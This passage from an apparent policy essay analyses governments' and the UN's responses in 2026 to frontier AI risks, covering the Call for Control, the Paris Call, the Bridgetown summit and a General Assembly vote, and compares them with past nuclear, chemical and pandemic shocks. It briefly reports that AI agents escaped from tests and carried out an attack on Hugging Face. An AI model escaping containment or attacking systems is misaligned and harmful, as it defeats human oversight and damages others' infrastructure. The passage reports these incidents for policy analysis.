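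The countries that did not sign include those with the most for an inspector to examine, above all the United States and China, but also Britain, home of Google DeepMind, and France, home of Mistral. The same pattern appeared in the earlier debates over sovereignty, although Germany, which had resisted binding rules in 2023, did sign.

Governments gave up little by signing the Call. Kazakhstan joined China's AI cooperation organisation in July and still supported the Call in September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was not among the first signatories, but said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc.

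The list is still a real change from 2023, when Sunak was briefly the only serving head of government to take up the idea. Twenty countries have endorsed a document that mentions verification and a new institution. Together they could have produced a first draft, but they asked the UN's members to explore the idea instead.

### Reactions at the UN

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it appeared. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he urged member states to explore creating an institution. His own post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, is slightly weaker, welcoming the leadership of Stubb and Støre and describing what their statement asks for. Five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis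 and deepening inequality.

On the same day, the UN's Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief, which covered AI safety and the risk of humans losing control. According to The Straits Times, the Panel said existing safeguards were "unravelling" and called for new ones. The Advisory Body had hoped a panel would provide this sort of evidence, but the brief did not oblige states to start negotiating.

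On 23 September Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. The Associated Press summed up their message in the headline *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). The United States did not soften its position, which Kratsios restated to the Council that week.

Singapore offered the most concrete next step. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Call because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. Its foreign minister then suggested a UN framework convention, a kind of treaty that usually sets out general aims and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. States could therefore begin without agreeing on inspection, but they could also stop at the general aims.

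Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wanted tougher rules but disliked the Call. He told cash.ch that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He thought governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

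This objection is strong, at least for the incidents of 2026, because the companies responsible were all American, and American prosecutors and regulators could have reached them without a treaty. It is weaker if the United States chooses not to act, as many of the Call's supporters fear. Spielkamp would answer that the EU can already order a model off its market.

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

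On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the Call for Control and the September meeting of the Security Council. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also see an urgent need for results on incident reporting and verification. But they write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which leaves little room for a single powerful agency.

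OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French group that works on AI safety, said the document lacked a strong means of enforcement. Two weeks later, in a video message reported by dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they could enter a market. Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar means of enforcement in 2023, aimed at countries rather than companies. Macron gave no sign that France or the EU was about to impose such a requirement.

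That message went to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted on 23 November. Guterres opened it by asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, he and Mottley asked states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

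The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, and help for countries to implement them. Guterres also listed independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. These two are closer to inspection than anything in the Global Digital Compact. But Gill had said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and that it was not a treaty or a regulation.

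Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the outcome a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his one-year deadline will fall to his successor. He said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

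Much of the summit dealt with unequal capacity between countries. Gill said that rich countries had about 500 computer incident response teams and poor countries had only six. Guterres sought initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity, but the closing statement named no donors. Mottley wanted buyers of AI to have an off switch, and she thought a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Both measures would help a small country that suffers an accident, and neither would require inspectors to enter American data centres.

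### The vote in the General Assembly

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI, which supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

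The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, says the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Neither report mentions inspection or the institution proposed in the Call for Control. The reported dispute was over technology sharing and development aid, issues that would have been familiar to the delegates who negotiated the IAEA statute.

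The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, before the incidents. The United States, which cast one of the votes against, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The November vote was much more divided, though the comparison is imperfect because many Western governments would have been wary of any resolution that Russia had written with Belarus and North Korea. Still, the incidents had not made the Assembly more united on AI. No signatory of the Call is known to have submitted a text of its own by late November.

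### How much the incidents explain

The Call came nine weeks after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack. Several other things happened in those weeks, and some calls for international rules had come earlier, so the timing suggests a policy window but doesn't establish one.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before the Call |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Altman tells the India summit that the world may need something like the IAEA | 7 months |
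| June | Altman asks the G7 for an "international forum" on AI guardrails | 3 months |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 63 days |
| 26 August | METR publishes its account | 26 days |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warns that AI could kill everyone by 2030 | 13 days |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 9 days |
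| About 14 September | Støre and Stubb agree to lead an appeal | 7 days |

SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports Altman's request in June, which shows that the idea was circulating among leaders before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet no government produced anything like the Call in the months between the India summit and the attack, or in the seven weeks after OpenAI's finding. Støre and Stubb agreed on the Call about two days after Amodei's essay, at a dinner for European leaders in Finland planned as a discussion of the Arctic.

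Støre himself pointed to the warnings. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before the launch, he said it was striking that the heads of three leading American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He was contacting foreign colleagues to work out a political response. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) also reported him saying that the initiative was a response to concerns raised by people from AI companies.

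The effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate. If Amodei, Altman and the staff who spoke out did so partly because agents had escaped from tests, the July attack influenced Støre through them. An executive's claim that companies may lose control is also more believable two months after such a loss of control. But executives had issued grave warnings in 2023 without any such incident, and Guterres and Sunak responded within weeks, so the warnings of 2026 might have had some effect without the incidents.

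The UN calendar also explains part of the timing. Heads of government gather in New York every September, and Støre said he had spent the preceding week calling countries to gain as much support as possible for the occasion. If OpenAI's agents had attacked in January, the nine weeks would have ended in March, when few leaders would have been in New York to sign.

There is better evidence that attention to AI rose. Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about it during the Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But the comparison spans nine years, and leaders had many other reasons to talk about AI by 2026, so it cannot show how much the events of July contributed to the rise.

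Industry was also divided. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg continued to favour rapid development and investment, according to Mediafax. A government that did not want to act could find prominent executives who agreed with it.

### Whether a deadlier accident would be different

Supporters of the missing-accident explanation can reply that nobody died at Hugging Face. A larger disaster would get more attention and might change how governments see the race between them. If the United States and China both came to see an open race as ruinous, a mutual limit would be worthwhile to them even with less certainty of catching cheating.

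Earlier shocks give limited support to this hope. The table compares the time from each event to the main international result.

| Event | What already existed | International result | Time | New inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines on reporting and assistance | Two conventions | 5 months | None |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | IAEA safeguards | Model Additional Protocol | 6 years | Yes, in states that accept it |
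| Fukushima, March 2011 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Declaration without legal force | 4 years | None |
| Sarin attack at Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors | Agreed plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons | 5 weeks | Yes, in Syria |
| Covid-19, from late 2019 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Appeals to start talks | 4 months so far | None |

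Covid-19 killed millions of people. In May 2021 an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members recommended that WHO gain the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice, with access to relevant sites. Governments left that power out of the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025 and specified in it that WHO's secretariat cannot direct national law. By then, the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO.

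Inspectors gained new powers in Syria after far fewer deaths. The United States had threatened air strikes, then agreed on a disarmament plan with Russia, Syria's ally. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 27 September the Security Council had endorsed the inspections. In Syria, as in Iraq, an inspectorate already existed and powerful states wanted it to inspect a weaker state, whereas an AI agency would have had to inspect the powerful states themselves.

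It would also matter whose system caused the disaster. After Three Mile Island, American regulators and power companies changed their own practices, while the main international result was a set of guidelines. If an American model killed Americans, Congress might well pass a licensing law and still see no need for foreign inspectors. If a Chinese model killed Americans, Washington might blame Beijing and tighten its chip controls. An agency would have its best chance after a disaster that hurt both countries and that neither could blame on the other, but only a narrow range of disasters would meet those conditions.

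The remedy for an AI accident would depend on the kind of failure. Moscow's delay in reporting Chernobyl led to a convention on early notification. If criminals caused the next serious AI accident by misusing an openly released model, an agency that inspected the largest data centres would look like the wrong remedy.

The evidence from 2026 covers a single episode and only about four months. It is enough to reject the simple claim that governments would create an agency once something went wrong, because something did go wrong and the host states continued to oppose or avoid creating one. It does not rule out that a worse accident would lead to an agency. No incident could rule that out, because people can always say afterwards that it was too small. Those who believe the explanation should therefore say in advance how large the accident has to be.

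A draft text for an institution would help in the meantime. In 1986 the experts in Vienna finished two conventions in under four weeks, working from existing guidelines. Støre and Stubb had a week and no such text to build on. If governments meet Guterres's deadline of November 2027, they will at least have agreed on a framework for managing the risks, though by Gill's description it won't be the charter of an inspectorate.
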